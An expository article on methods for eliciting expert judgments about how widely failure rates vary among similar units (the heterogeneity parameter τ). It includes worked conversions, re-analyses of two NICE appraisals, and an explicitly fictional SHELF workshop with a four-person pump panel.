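# Eliciting Expert Judgment About How Much Failure Rates Vary Among Similar Systems

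## Questions that reveal what an expert believes about spread

When a system such as a new pump has little failure data of its own, analysts estimate how often it will fail partly from the records of similar systems, which statisticians call pooling or borrowing. How much they can borrow depends on how widely failure rates differ from one system to the next. If the systems are nearly alike, the other systems' records are almost as useful as the new one's own. If the systems differ widely, those records are of little help. Where the data are too thin to measure the differences, analysts ask experts to judge them through a structured procedure called elicitation.

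The quantity they need is the between-unit spread, written τ. It is the standard deviation of the true failure rates, on a log or log-odds scale, across a group of similar units (pumps, plants, clinical studies). Experts may be unwilling or unable to give a good estimate of it when asked directly. Even an engineer with thirty years of pump experience has not observed τ directly. Alhussain and Oakley (2017), in *Eliciting judgements about uncertain population means and variances*, do not expect experts to be willing to judge a variance directly, because it is too abstract. Morgan, Wason and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters*, cite evidence from Garthwaite and colleagues (2005) that people are poor at estimating standard deviations.

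The logarithmic scale makes τ even harder to judge. Values of 0.5 and 1.0 sound close, but at 0.5 the pumps near the top of the group fail about 7 times as often as the pumps near the bottom, and at 1.0 they fail about 50 times as often. An engineer can dispute a 7-fold difference in failure rates, which she can't do with a τ of 0.5.

She may also answer a different question from the one the analyst had in mind. Suppose she is certain that all the pumps in a family fail at the same rate, but has little idea what that rate is. Her uncertainty about any one pump is wide, but her τ is zero. If she is asked loosely how much the rate could vary, she may well report her uncertainty about the rate instead of the variation between pumps. So a usable question has to be about differences between units. It also has to let her express uncertainty about those differences, because the analysis needs a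 whole probability distribution for τ (a prior, in Bayesian terms, which describes her beliefs before the new data come in).

### The ratio of the largest rate to the smallest

The best-developed alternative comes from medicine, where the units are clinical trials and the quantity that differs between them is a treatment effect, usually an odds ratio. Ren, Oakley and Stevens (2018), in *Incorporating Genuine Prior Information about Between-Study Heterogeneity*, ask the expert about R, the 97.5th percentile of the effects across a population of trials divided by the 2.5th. If the logarithms of the effects follow a normal distribution, those two percentiles lie 1.96 standard deviations either side of the middle, so ln R = 3.92 τ and

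τ = ln R / 3.92.

An R of 10 gives a τ of 0.59. Percentiles are somewhat abstract, so the facilitator (the person who runs the session) speaks of the largest and smallest effect that could arise over a set of studies. She explains what "largest" and "smallest" will mean in the analysis and asks the expert to ignore chance differences within each study. The same arithmetic works for failure rates or odds of failure.

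The questioning has three stages, and it stops wherever the expert runs out of things to say.

1. Can she be certain that the effects are identical in every study? If so, τ is zero and the analysis can treat all the studies as measuring one effect, which is called complete pooling. Few experts will be certain.
2. Can she name a maximum plausible R, beyond which values are too implausible to contemplate? Ren and colleagues do not ask for a minimum, because they think few experts would want to rule out R = 1.
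3. Does she find some values between 1 and her maximum more likely than others? If so, the facilitator divides the range into bins of equal width and hands her chips, say 20, each worth a probability of 0.05. Five chips in the bin from 2 to 3 express a 25% probability that R lies there.

Software then fits a gamma or lognormal distribution to R − 1 and converts it to a distribution for τ. The facilitator reads the result back as probabilities for four bands of τ: low (up to 0.1), moderate (0.1 to 0.5), high (0.5 to 1.0) and extreme (above 1.0). Ren and colleagues adapted these bands from a textbook by Spiegelhalter and colleagues. In Ren and colleagues' 20-chip illustration, with a maximum R of 10, the expert's chips gave probabilities of about 0.03 for low, 0.87 for moderate and 0.10 for high. An appendix to a 2017 preprint by Ren, Oakley and Stevens gives the values of R at the band boundaries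 as 1.48 at τ = 0.1, 7.10 at 0.5 and 50.40 at 1.0.

Those labels may mislead outside medicine. An odds ratio compares two groups of patients within the same trial, so much of what makes one hospital's patients sicker than another's cancels out. Those differences don't cancel in a raw failure rate, so a τ of 1 that would seem extreme to a trialist may be ordinary among pumps that work in different water. A facilitator who asks about failure rates should probably read back the ratios without the labels.

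When an expert cannot name a maximum R, Ren and colleagues use as the prior a distribution that Turner and colleagues (2012) estimated from a large database of past meta-analyses (statistical syntheses of several trials). Its median τ is about 0.28, which makes R about 3. If the expert can give a maximum R and nothing more, Ren and colleagues cut the distribution off at that maximum. *Empirical prior distributions for treatment-by-subgroup interaction heterogeneity in random-effects meta-analysis* (2026) describes the general method, which is to estimate how τ varies across past syntheses and use the predicted distribution for the next one as its prior. This requires data on many comparable groups, and for most kinds of machine nothing like Turner's database exists. Even in medicine, Ren and colleagues doubt that the odds-ratio collections transfer to other measures such as hazard ratios.

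When nobody asks experts about spread, analysts sometimes assume there is none. Ren and colleagues reviewed 183 submissions by drug companies to NICE, which appraises treatments for the health service in England. The submissions included 24 network meta-analyses (which compare several treatments through the trials that connect them) that used only a fixed effect model, which amounts to setting τ to zero. In 17 of the 24, the company's reason was that there were too few studies to do otherwise. A shortage of studies makes τ uncertain, but it doesn't support a value of zero.

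They then re-analysed two of these appraisals. One, TA163, concerned infliximab for acute severe ulcerative colitis. Four trials connected three treatments (placebo, infliximab and ciclosporin), and the outcome was surgery to remove the colon within three months. The table gives the odds ratio for ciclosporin against placebo under five assumptions about τ. Values below 1 favour ciclosporin.

| Assumption about τ | Odds ratio (95% interval) | 95% interval for a new trial | Probability that τ is extreme (above 1) |
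|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (the company's model) | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.44) | none given | 0 |
| Any value from 0 to 5 equally likely | 0.02 (0 to 1.46) | 0 to 33.02 | 0.87 |
| Turner's distribution | 0.11 (0.01 to 0.48) | 0.01 to 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Turner's distribution, cut off at R = 10 | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.48) | 0.03 to 0.54 | 0 |
| Elicited | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.47) | 0.02 to 0.56 | 0 |

The second row is the usual "vague" prior, which is not neutral. Before any trial data, it puts four fifths of its probability on extreme spread, and at its upper end R would exceed 300 million. Four trials were too few to correct that, so the analysis ended with a probability of 0.87 that odds ratios differ fifty-fold or more from trial to trial, and the interval was too wide to show ciclosporin's benefit. Milder defaults have the same problem to a lesser degree. *bayprior* (2026), a software package for eliciting priors,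 includes a worked example with three historical trials and a half-normal prior of scale 1 on τ, which still puts nearly a third of the probability above 1.

In a way the elicited row is a success, but the zero in its last column came from the prior. Shijie Ren, a co-author, supplied the judgments to illustrate the method, placing 34 chips between R = 1 and R = 10. Her prior gave probabilities of 0.01, 0.85 and 0.14 to low, moderate and high spread, and the analysis returned the same three numbers. The four trials added no information about τ. Measures of model fit ranged only from 33.4 to 35.2 across the five models, so the data could not show which row to believe.

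The fourth row required only one judgment from the expert, that R could not exceed 10, yet its intervals are almost the same as those from the full set of chips. Most of the benefit came from ruling out absurdly large values of R. This helps an analyst whose experts balk at the third stage. Ren and colleagues call excluding extreme values the minimum requirement when data are sparse.

In the other re-analysis, TA336, six trials compared the effects of eight treatments for type 2 diabetes on body weight. For a continuous measurement like weight, the method elicits judgments about the odds of passing some cut-off and then converts back to kilograms. The vague prior left a probability of 0.35 on extreme spread and an interval from −6.10 to 2.70 kg for empagliflozin against placebo. With another of Ren's priors, the interval ran from −2.76 to −0.80 kg, compared with −2.18 to −1.35 kg under the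 company's assumption of zero spread. Here the data did change the probabilities of the bands slightly, from 0.06, 0.88 and 0.06 to 0.08, 0.88 and 0.03.

The word "largest" is the weak point of the ratio question. The divisor 3.92 is right only if the expert is thinking of the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of a large population, and people tend to think of units they have met. The gap between the highest and lowest of five units drawn from a normal distribution averages only 2.33 standard deviations; for ten units it averages 3.08, and for a hundred about 5.0. If an engineer knows five plants and remembers a tenfold gap between the best and the worst, dividing ln 10 by 3.92 gives a τ of 0.59, when 0.99 would be nearer the truth. A τ of 0.99 corresponds to an R of about 48. The interviewer can ask how many units she has in mind and use the right divisor, or ask her to imagine a hundred units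 and set aside the two or three at each end.

Chance can lead experts to overstate the spread in failure rates. Pumps that share a true rate of two failures per decade can easily have ten-year records of zero, one and four failures, and an engineer who remembers those records will report a spread that doesn't exist. The instruction to ignore sampling variability is therefore important, though it is hard to follow.

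The divisor also depends on how the question is worded. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026), which concerns effects measured in several genomic studies, suggests asking how large a discrepancy between two comparable studies could be at most. On the log scale, the difference between two randomly picked units has a standard deviation of √2 τ, so a ratio that such a pair would exceed only 5% of the time corresponds to τ = ln(ratio) / 2.77. An answer of "ten times" then means a τ of 0.83, whereas it would mean 0.59 if it described the range of a whole population.

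Finally, if experts place chips in equal bins of R, the corresponding bins of τ are unequal. The bin from 1 to 2 covers τ from 0 to 0.18, nearly a third of the range up to R = 10, while the bin from 9 to 10 covers a range of less than 0.03. An expert who thinks the units are nearly alike has only one bin in which to express that belief. Morgan and colleagues note more generally that answers given in chips depend on the range and bins the facilitator chooses, and that asking for percentiles is less affected by such choices.

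### The share of units between the median and a chosen point

Alhussain and Oakley start from a different observation, that people can judge proportions. Morgan and colleagues agree, at least for doctors, whose everyday decisions run in proportions of patients. The facilitator fixes the middle of the group and asks what share of the units falls between that median, m, and some higher point, c. If the units are tightly bunched, nearly all of the upper half will lie below c and the share will be close to 50%. If they are widely scattered, many will lie beyond it and the share will be small. For failure rates whose logarithms follow a normal distribution, the conversion is

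τ = (ln c − ln m) / Φ⁻¹(0.5 + share),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve (0.9 becomes 1.28, for instance).

Suppose the median pump fails on 1% of demands and c is 3%. If an expert puts 40% of the pumps between 1% and 3%, then τ, the standard deviation of the log failure rate, is 1.099 / 1.282, or 0.86, and R, the ratio of the 97.5th to the 2.5th percentile of failure rates, is about 29. If she says 30%, τ is 1.31 and R is about 167. A difference of ten percentage points, which seems negligible to most people, makes R nearly six times as large.

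The expert will be unsure of the share because she is unsure of τ, and the method uses that uncertainty. The facilitator asks for a lower and an upper limit on the share and treats them as her 5th and 95th percentiles. A high share means a low τ, so the limits swap when converted, and "between 30 and 40%" becomes a 90% range for τ from 0.86 to 1.31. Software then fits a distribution through the two points. The method's proponents have found in practice that experts give such outer limits more easily than percentiles nearer the middle. They accept a drawback, since calibration studies tend to find that people do worse the further out the percentile. Morgan and colleagues report the opposite preference from other clinical work, where experts found most likely values more natural than tail values. The question seems unsettled, and a facilitator can reasonably try both.

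If c is too high, the expert will correctly say that practically all of the upper half lies below it, and a share of 50% makes τ zero whatever she believes. Alhussain and Oakley suggest placing c a third of the way from the median to the highest value she considers plausible. On the log scale, a third of the way from 1% to 27% is 3%, so the example above suits an expert whose highest plausible failure rate is about 27%. Alhussain and Oakley also find that answers between 20% and 45% give the most stable values of τ. Within that range, an error of one percentage point changes τ by 4 to 6%. At a share of 5%, the same error changes τ by about a fifth, and the facilitator should start again with a larger c. The expert should also know beforehand how the facilitator chose c, or she may read the interval as a hint.

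Only some intervals give unambiguous answers. Alhussain and Oakley (2020), in *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes*, list the forms that work: everything below a point, everything above a point, an interval that starts or ends at the median, or one centred on it. For example, suppose the median failure rate is 1% and the expert says that 8% of pumps have rates between 2% and 4%. That answer fits a τ of 0.5, because few pumps have rates above 2%, but it fits a τ of 3.3 equally well, because most pumps in the upper half have rates above 4%.

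The 2017 paper includes a real elicitation, and it is instructive. A translator judged how long he takes to turn a page of a book about creative writing from English into Arabic. His mean was about 35 minutes, and he put between 33% and 40% of pages in the interval from 35 to 45 minutes. He approved the curves the facilitator drew from this. Then the facilitator turned them into something he could recognise: out of 100 pages, the fifth quickest would take between 12 and 23 minutes. That was too slow, he thought. He lowered his shares to between 30% and 35%, and the implied standard deviation rose from about 9 minutes to about 10.6. He knew his own work as well as anyone could, had done several practice rounds, and still gave a spread on the first pass that he rejected as too small once he saw its consequences. (One translator proves little, and a later section takes up whether experts do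 this in general.)

The 2020 paper applies the method to planning trials. The expert supposes that a drug works as well as expected on average, and judges what proportion of patients would still fail to benefit. In the worked example, a range of 20 to 40% gives a standard deviation between 0.24 and 0.8 on the outcome scale. Alhussain and Oakley also use simulation to check for bad answers. When they changed the range to 5 to 10%, a trial with one patient in each arm had a 41% chance of nearly settling whether the drug works, which no sensible person would believe. The same check works for pumps. If the expert's τ is so small that one pump's record would nearly settle the failure rate of the next, the facilitator should tell her so.

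The expert judges the share while supposing that the median is exactly m, and the method assumes that her beliefs about the median and the spread are independent. Alhussain and Oakley defend this assumption with the example of a runner's times over 5 km. Someone who knows nothing about the runner would expect her times to vary less if she is fast than if she is slow. Someone who knows her well already has a good estimate of her mean time, and small revisions to it would hardly change their view of the variation. The argument is good for well-informed experts but weaker for badly informed ones, who are often the only ones available. The method also assumes a normal distribution, which is more worrying for failure data. The share between the median and c describes the body of the distribution, and the formula relies only on the normal curve to extrapolate from it to the 97.5th percentile. If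 a few rogue units fail far more often than the rest, the share question will miss them, though the ratio question might not.

Alhussain's doctoral thesis, *Eliciting Beliefs About Uncertain Population Means and Variances* (2014), extended the method to lognormal and logit-normal populations. The logit-normal version is the better choice when failure rates approach 100%.

### Predictions about a second unit

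Older methods ask only for predictions, not parameters. *Re-examining informative prior elicitation* describes work of this kind by Winkler and colleagues (1978), Kadane and colleagues (1980) and Garthwaite and Dickey (1988), all of it on priors for regression models. Garthwaite and Dickey ask the expert to consider two observations made under identical conditions and give her median for the absolute difference between them. The equivalent for failure rates would be to ask for the median ratio, q, of the worse rate to the better for two pumps picked at random. Then τ = ln q / 0.954, because half of all such pairs differ by less than 0.954 standard deviations on the log scale. An expert who says that two pumps typically differ by a factor of 2 implies a τ of 0.73 and an R of about 17. An R that large surprises people, so it is worth reading back to the expert.

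One such answer gives a best guess for the spread but doesn't show how sure the expert is of it. Garthwaite and Dickey assess her confidence by telling her a hypothetical difference for the first pair and asking for her median for a further pair. The further her median moves from her original answer towards the hypothetical difference, the less confident she was about the spread.

A related question gets at τ through what one unit teaches about another. Suppose the engineer's middle estimate for any pump in the family is 1%, with a 95% range from 0.1% to 10%. The facilitator says: imagine that the first pump turns out to have a long-run rate of 4%; what is your middle estimate for the second? If she stays at 1%, she thinks one pump says nothing about the next, so her whole uncertainty is about differences between pumps. If she moves all the way to 4%, she thinks the pumps are copies of one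 another and her uncertainty was about their common rate. Call the fraction of the distance that she moves, on the log scale, ρ, and the ratio between the ends of her original range W (here 100). Then

τ = (ln W / 3.92) × √(1 − ρ).

The first factor is her total uncertainty about one pump, and ρ is the fraction of its variance that all the pumps share. If she moves her estimate to 2%, ρ is one half, τ is 0.83 and R is about 26. If she moves it to 3%, τ is 0.54 and R is about 8.

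Alhussain and Oakley doubt that people can supply the judgments the formula requires. An expert may not find an invented result credible, or may not react to it as she would to a real one. Even if she does, she is unlikely to weigh it against her prior knowledge as Bayes' theorem requires. She may also ignore how much evidence the result contains. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1971 that people expect small samples to resemble the population far more closely than they do. A pump that failed 4 times in 100 demands should change her beliefs less than a pump whose long-run rate is 4%, but experts tend to treat them alike. Stating the long-run rate, as above, avoids this problem. A surprising first result may also change her mind about τ, which the formula holds fixed.

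Plain predictions, made with no hypothetical data, may leave out the expert's uncertainty about the spread, τ, without anyone noticing. To predict the next pump properly, she must average over all the spreads she considers possible, but Alhussain and Oakley suspect that people instead pick one likely spread and predict from that.

The question is still a decent way to test a value of τ, though a poor way to obtain one. After the expert has answered the ratio question, the facilitator can work out how much her answer implies she should change her estimate for the second pump, and ask whether she would really change it that much.

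### Judgments of relevance

Some analysts ask experts how much the other units' data should count instead of asking about spread. Morgan and colleagues call the quantities behind such questions borrowing parameters, which measure how similar subsets of data are or how relevant historical data are to a new trial. For their mapping study, they searched in October 2024 and found 366 publications on Bayesian elicitation for clinical trials. They kept the 41 that elicited a treatment effect or a borrowing parameter from experts and described the process in enough detail to follow. Of these, 14 concerned rare diseases, where borrowing matters most because trials are so small.

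Morgan and colleagues found little for anyone hoping to copy an established technique. The 41 publications contained six distinct ways of questioning experts, and over half used some variant of the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), in which experts judge alone, discuss and then agree on one distribution. Researchers elicited borrowing parameters in largely the same way as treatment effects. Morgan and colleagues found no adaptation for rare diseases and no formal framework for clinical trials in general. However, their study excluded health technology assessments, the field Ren and colleagues write for, so it did not cover the method with the most fully worked-out questions about spread.

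Morgan and colleagues single out one departure, by Rietbergen and colleagues (2011), who asked an expert to rank previous studies by their relevance to the current trial. An expert who has read the studies can do this easily, without any statistics. But a ranking doesn't show how large τ is, because study A can be more relevant than study B whether τ is tiny and both are nearly perfect guides or τ is huge and both are nearly worthless.

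Experts can weight past studies on a numerical scale. *Expert Elicitation of Study Weights for Bayesian Analysis and Meta-Analysis* (2014) describes a trial in which four experts weighted four historical studies using an internet Delphi, a procedure in which experts answer in successive rounds. The procedure seemed useful despite problems with the panel, including the burden on respondents, and the paper recommends sensitivity analyses on the number of rounds. The trial was a small feasibility test and did not establish whether the weights were good.

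A weight can be turned into a τ, and doing so exposes the problem with it. Suppose the expert says that a past unit's data should count at a fraction α of their face value. On the log scale that unit's rate comes with a sampling variance v, roughly 1 divided by the number of failures it recorded. Counting the data at weight α inflates the variance to v/α. If both units belong to one group and nothing else is known about the group, the past unit predicts the new one with variance v + 2τ², because each strays from the group's average by its own amount. Setting the two equal gives

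τ = √( v(1 − α) / 2α ).

An expert who says to count a past unit's record "at half" implies a τ of 0.35 and an R of 4 if that unit had 4 failures, but a τ of 0.07 and an R of 1.3 if it had 100. These are very different beliefs about how alike the units are, and she can't know which one she has expressed unless she has considered the length of the record, which nobody asked her to do. A sensible expert would give a longer record a lower fraction, because with abundant data only the difference between units limits the record's value. But people's instinct is probably to give a longer record more credit.

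The same difficulty affects software settings. *bayprior* lets the analyst mix an informative prior with a vague one, and its example gives the vague part a weight of 0.20. This is a sensible safeguard against borrowing too much, but the 0.20 doesn't come from a question put to an expert. The package also reports the full distribution for τ, so a reviewer can see how much difference between trials the borrowing assumed, which an expert could dispute.

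A relevance judgment is still useful earlier, for deciding which units belong in the group. For the spread within the group, the ratio question is the one to begin with. The share question is a good check because its answer depends on the middle of the distribution rather than the ends, which determine the ratio.

| What the facilitator asks for | Conversion to τ | Who can answer | How it fails |
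|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the largest rate to the smallest, R | ln R / 3.92 | Anyone who knows enough units to call some ratio absurd | She thinks of the few units she has met, or takes luck in short records for real difference |
| Share of units between the median m and a point c | (ln c − ln m) / Φ⁻¹(0.5 + share) | Someone at ease with proportions who has already settled on a median | A few points of share multiply R; a badly placed c; rogue units in the tail go unseen |
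| Typical ratio q between two units picked at random | ln q / 0.954 | Someone who has compared units side by side | Striking pairs come to mind before typical ones; no measure of how sure she is |
| Estimate for a second unit, given the first unit's rate | (ln W / 3.92) × √(1 − ρ) | Few people without training in probability | She discounts the invented result, or weighs it in a way that Bayes' theorem would not |
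| Weight α for a past unit's data | √( v(1 − α) / 2α ) | Someone who knows the past studies in detail | The same weight means a different τ for every length of record |
| Ranking of past studies by relevance | None | The same person, with less effort | An order has no scale |

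## Running a SHELF workshop on spread

SHELF, which O'Hagan developed with Jeremy Oakley, is a procedure for choosing qualified experts and combining their answers when they disagree. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, explains it step by step using a workshop he ran in July 2014 for a UK Department of Health project. There, five experts judged how much the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035.

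That target was a single number that somebody could in principle count in 2035. The spread of failure rates describes a whole group of units, and nobody will ever observe it exactly, which affects nearly every step. The fictional panel of four in this section must judge how widely failure rates differ among a group of cooling-water pumps.

### Before the workshop

The facilitator has to settle which pumps the question is about. SHELF's templates have a field for defining the quantity, and every expert must agree to the definition before judging. For a spread, the definition has to specify the units and the limits of the group, because each extra kind of pump an expert includes tends to increase R. Two experts who agree about every pump can still give very different values of R if they have different groups in mind.

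The fictional panel's definition covers the 80 pumps of one model now in service at 20 power plants. A pump's failure rate is the long-run fraction of demands on which it would fail to start, under its current maintenance. With 80 pumps, R is the ratio of the highest failure rate to the lowest after removing the two pumps with the highest rates and the two with the lowest. The pump the analyst wants to learn about should be one of the 80, and nothing known beforehand should mark it as better or worse than the others.

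O'Hagan advises inviting four to eight experts, since more people usually lengthen the discussion without adding knowledge. He would leave out anyone who will defer to another expert or whose opinions are too fixed to take account of other people's. If someone with fixed opinions is very eminent, they can send in written judgments for the panel to consider. When experts are judging a spread, breadth of experience probably matters more than depth. Someone who has looked after one pump for thirty years knows a lot about its failure rate but very little about R. The fictional panel has a maintenance engineer, a statistician, a designer who works for the manufacturer, and a safety inspector. The designer has an interest in the pumps being alike, and the first SHELF template has a place to declare it.

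The facilitator's team then compiles the relevant data into an evidence dossier that the experts can use during the meeting. The dossier is meant to counter the availability heuristic, the tendency to give most weight to whatever comes to mind most easily. The experts read a draft and point out what is missing, a step that the University of Sheffield's *Evidence dossier template* also includes. A dossier about spread needs the number of demands and failures for each pump, because an industry average of 1.1% contains no information about τ.

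Experts also need training, and written instructions may not be enough. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried a questionnaire method that asked for probabilities, it emailed detailed instructions, but the answers showed that the experts had either not read or not understood them. This led to an online course in the judgments SHELF requires. O'Hagan still runs a practice elicitation, and in 2014 the training, the practice and the review of the dossier took the whole morning.

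A panel on spread also has to learn to keep the variability between pumps separate from its own uncertainty. The two are easy to confuse because both are expressed in percentiles. R compares two percentiles of the pumps' failure rates, while an expert's quartiles for R describe her uncertainty about that comparison. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that she could watch all 80 pumps forever. Her uncertainty about R would vanish, but the pumps' failure rates would still differ. A good practice question would be about a spread that the facilitator can look up, such as the spread in population among a country's towns, so that the experts can see how far off they were.

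### Four private distributions

The panel estimates the typical failure rate first, because questions about spread are easier to answer once the middle of the group is fixed. It goes through the full procedure for the median pump and agrees on a middle estimate of 1% of demands, with quartiles of 0.7% and 1.4%. The panel then answers the questions about R as if the median were exactly 1%.

Each expert writes down a plausible range for R without talking to the others. The facilitator tests each end of the range by asking the expert to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside it. If she would believe the report, the range is too narrow. Starting with the extremes is meant to counter overconfidence. The range doesn't stand for any particular probability, because people don't distinguish well between "95% sure" and "almost sure". O'Hagan asked people on one of his courses for an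 upper limit on how long a taxi to Heathrow would take. Whether he asked first for a 95% limit or for one they were almost sure of, the average answer was about 90 minutes. He notes that the sample was small.

The expert then gives a median, which R is equally likely to be above or below, and quartiles, which divide each half into two equally likely parts. These were the panel's answers:

| Expert | Plausible range for R | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | τ at the median |
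|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance engineer | 1.5 to 15 | 3 | 4 | 5.5 | 0.35 |
| Statistician | 3 to 100 | 9 | 15 | 25 | 0.69 |
| Designer | 1.2 to 8 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 0.23 |
| Inspector | 2 to 50 | 6 | 9 | 14 | 0.56 |

An expert who adjusts inwards from both ends of the plausible range may set the median of a ratio too high. O'Hagan argues that the two ends act as anchors that pull the median in opposite directions and roughly cancel, but a ratio's range extends much further above the median than below it, more so than for ordinary SHELF targets. Halfway between 3 and 100 is about 52, more than three times the statistician's own median. Drawing the scale in doublings (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) should help, since the halfway point is then about 17.

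Software fits a curve to each expert's answers. R cannot be less than 1, so the curves start there, and a lognormal distribution for R − 1 fits all four experts' answers closely. A rough fit is enough at this stage because the curves serve mainly to start the discussion.

### Discussion

The facilitator now shows everyone the four curves and asks the experts to give their reasons, citing the dossier where possible. O'Hagan advises facilitators to bring in the quieter members, stop people repeating themselves, and remember that an argument isn't twice as valid because two people make it. When the experts are judging a spread, the facilitator should also ask each one which pumps she had in mind, and whether her evidence was about the pumps themselves or about records of them.

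The maintenance engineer answered the ratio question with five pumps in mind, the worst of which fails four times as often as the best. This is the question's weak point, because a fourfold gap among five pumps implies a larger gap across the whole group. The engineer's answer gives a τ of about 0.6 and an R of about 10.

The statistician's estimate of 15 for R came from records of twelve pumps of the previous model. The standard deviation of their log failure rates was 0.69, but each record contained only about four failures, and chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.5 in records that short. Subtracting the variances puts the real standard deviation nearer √(0.69² − 0.5²), or 0.48, which makes R about 6.5.

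The designer had relied on factory tests, in which every pump ran in clean water on the same bench. Those tests show how much the pumps differ when they leave the factory. The agreed definition covers pumps in service, where water and maintenance also vary, so 2.5 is closer to a lower limit than to an estimate.

The inspector had included pumps from two other manufacturers, and thought that her 9 might be a little high.

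The four medians had differed by a factor of six, mostly because the experts had different ideas of what the evidence measured. A real panel would rarely resolve its differences so easily, but these errors are common.

### The agreed distribution

Experts still disagree after an hour of discussion, and SHELF doesn't require them to agree. The facilitator asks what a rational impartial observer, whom O'Hagan calls RIO, might reasonably believe after seeing the private judgments and hearing the discussion. RIO would not agree completely with any expert, but would find some arguments more persuasive than others.

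O'Hagan recommends changing the form of the question at this point, because experts who have to agree on a median tend to haggle over their own medians. The facilitator picks three values and asks for RIO's probability that the quantity is above or below each. She chooses the lowest so that she expects 20 to 30% probability below it, and the highest so that she expects 20 to 30% above it. The middle value should have about 40 or 60% below it, since 50% is too easy an answer.

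For the pump panel she chose 5, 9 and 13. The experts agreed on a probability of 0.2 that R is below 5, 0.6 that it is below 9 and 0.2 that it is above 13. The fitted curve had a median of 7.9.

She then compared the curve with a plain average of the four private distributions. The average gave a 16% chance that R is below 2.5, and the group gave 1%. That gap was easy to justify, because about three quarters of the 16% came from the designer's factory tests and most of the rest from the maintenance engineer's five pumps. The average also gave an 8% chance that R is above 25, and the group gave 3%. The statistician's correction explained part of this difference, but the inspector pointed out that three of the 20 plants use brackish water and that nobody had records from them. The panel then lowered its middle probability from 0.6 to 0.55 and raised the chance that R is above 13 from 0.2 to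 0.25.

The final curve reproduces those answers almost exactly. R has a median of 8.3 and a 95% range from 2.8 to 31, so τ has a median of 0.54 and a 95% range from 0.26 to 0.88. The facilitator reads the result back in terms of pumps. If the typical pump fails on 1% of demands, RIO's middle estimate is that two of the 80 fail on more than 2.9% and two on fewer than 0.35%. She should also read back the ends of the range for τ, because an expert who finds either one absurd has a reason to revise. If τ is 0.26, two pumps fail on more than 1.7% of demands and two on fewer than 0.6%. If τ is 0.88, those thresholds are 5.6% and 0.18%.

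The completed templates form the record. They name the experts but do not attribute remarks or judgments to any of them, which is useful when experts are discussing whose pumps fail most often. The record should include the facilitator's challenges and the replies, and O'Hagan admits that his own 2014 record omits some of these. The experts as a group gave a probability of 0.2 to an increase of more than 4%, although only one of them had privately put it below 0.25. He remembers questioning this and hearing good reasons, but the record doesn't mention them. For a spread, the record should also include the definition of the group of systems and the units each expert had in mind.

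### Joining the spread to the typical rate

The analysis needs a joint distribution for the typical rate and the spread. If RIO would judge the two independent, the separate distributions are enough. O'Hagan's test is whether learning about one quantity would change beliefs about the other. The choice of quantities affects how close they are to independent. The best pump's rate and the worst pump's rate are linked, because a poor design raises both, but the median and the ratio R are much closer to independent. O'Hagan calls this replacement of one pair of quantities with another "elaboration", and prefers quantities that are also easier to think about.

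Sometimes the experts' judgment of the spread still depends on the median. The facilitator asked the pump panel what it would think if the median turned out to be 1.4% instead of 1%. The designer answered that a rate that high would suggest a fault common to the whole model, which would make the pumps more alike, and the others agreed.

SHELF's extension method deals with this. *Welcome to SHELF v4* (O'Hagan, 2019) introduced it with a template, slides and a worked example. The panel first gives a distribution for one quantity, here the median failure rate. It then gives a distribution for R, assuming that the median failure rate equals the median of the first distribution. Last, the panel gives only its median for R at a few other values of the median failure rate, and the software moves the whole curve for R up or down to match. The pump panel gave a median R of 10 for a median failure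 rate of 0.7%, and 7 for a rate of 1.4%.

The effect on τ alone is small, and its 95% range widens only to 0.24–0.91. But the link matters for the worst pumps. The middle estimate of the failure rate for the pump at the 97.5th percentile is 2.9% in both cases. The upper limit is about 8% with the link and about 10% without it, because the link makes a high typical rate and a wide spread less likely to occur together.

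SHELF also has a simpler template, in which experts give only the probability that both quantities lie on the same side of their medians. For this panel that would be about 0.37. Few engineers will have an opinion about this probability, though. O'Hagan warns that conditional judgments are appreciably harder than judgments about a single quantity, and that there is essentially no research on which kinds experts make reliably. If the panel sees no clear reason for a link, it is probably better to treat the two quantities as independent and say so in the record.

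### What the software does

Oakley (2026) released version 1.13.0 of the R package *SHELF* on 4 April 2026. According to the change log on R-universe, it adds an app, elicitSHELF(), that takes a panel through both the private judgments and RIO's. An earlier function, compareGroupRIO(), plots the group's curve beside the private ones and their average, the comparison the pump panel's facilitator made.

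Two functions deal with spread directly. The older, fitprecision(), fits a distribution to a population's precision, which is one divided by its variance, using judgments about what proportion of the population lies in an interval. The other, elicitHeterogen(), elicits R. Oakley's manual page for it, *Elicit a prior distribution for a random effects variance parameter*, describes a grid from 1 to 10 with nine equal bins, in which the user places chips. The app shows the resulting distribution for τ and prints code for a Bayesian model. That code uses the name R for the ratio minus its lower limit, so anyone who copies only part of it will get the wrong τ.

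The grid is poorly suited to a SHELF workshop. It holds only one set of chips, and its default upper limit of 10 would have excluded the statistician's median. Raising the limit to 100 makes each bin 11 wide, so the first bin would hold about 70% of the pump panel's probability. O'Hagan also prefers quartiles to chips because people tend to spread probability evenly over the bins they are given. In his small experiment on China's medal count at the next summer Olympics, people gave an average probability of 0.077 to "less than 60", but a total of 0.104 when he split that category in two. A facilitator can avoid the grid by entering quartiles for R in the general app, with a lower limit of 1, then drawing a large sample from the fitted curve and converting each value to τ.

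The SHELF website lists the methods of Ren and colleagues and of Alhussain and Oakley as work outside the SHELF project, with papers and code but no templates. Anyone who runs a workshop on spread therefore has to adapt the general SHELF template.

### Objections

When experts meet as a group, senior or forceful people may dominate and others may keep quiet. SHELF guards against this partly through the private round, in which all the experts write down their opinions before anyone can argue against them, and partly through the facilitator. A great deal therefore depends on the facilitator. O'Hagan says this person must have expertise in elicitation, whereas the SHELF home page suggests that an untrained facilitator should manage by following the documents carefully. There is no template for spread, so O'Hagan's stricter view seems safer.

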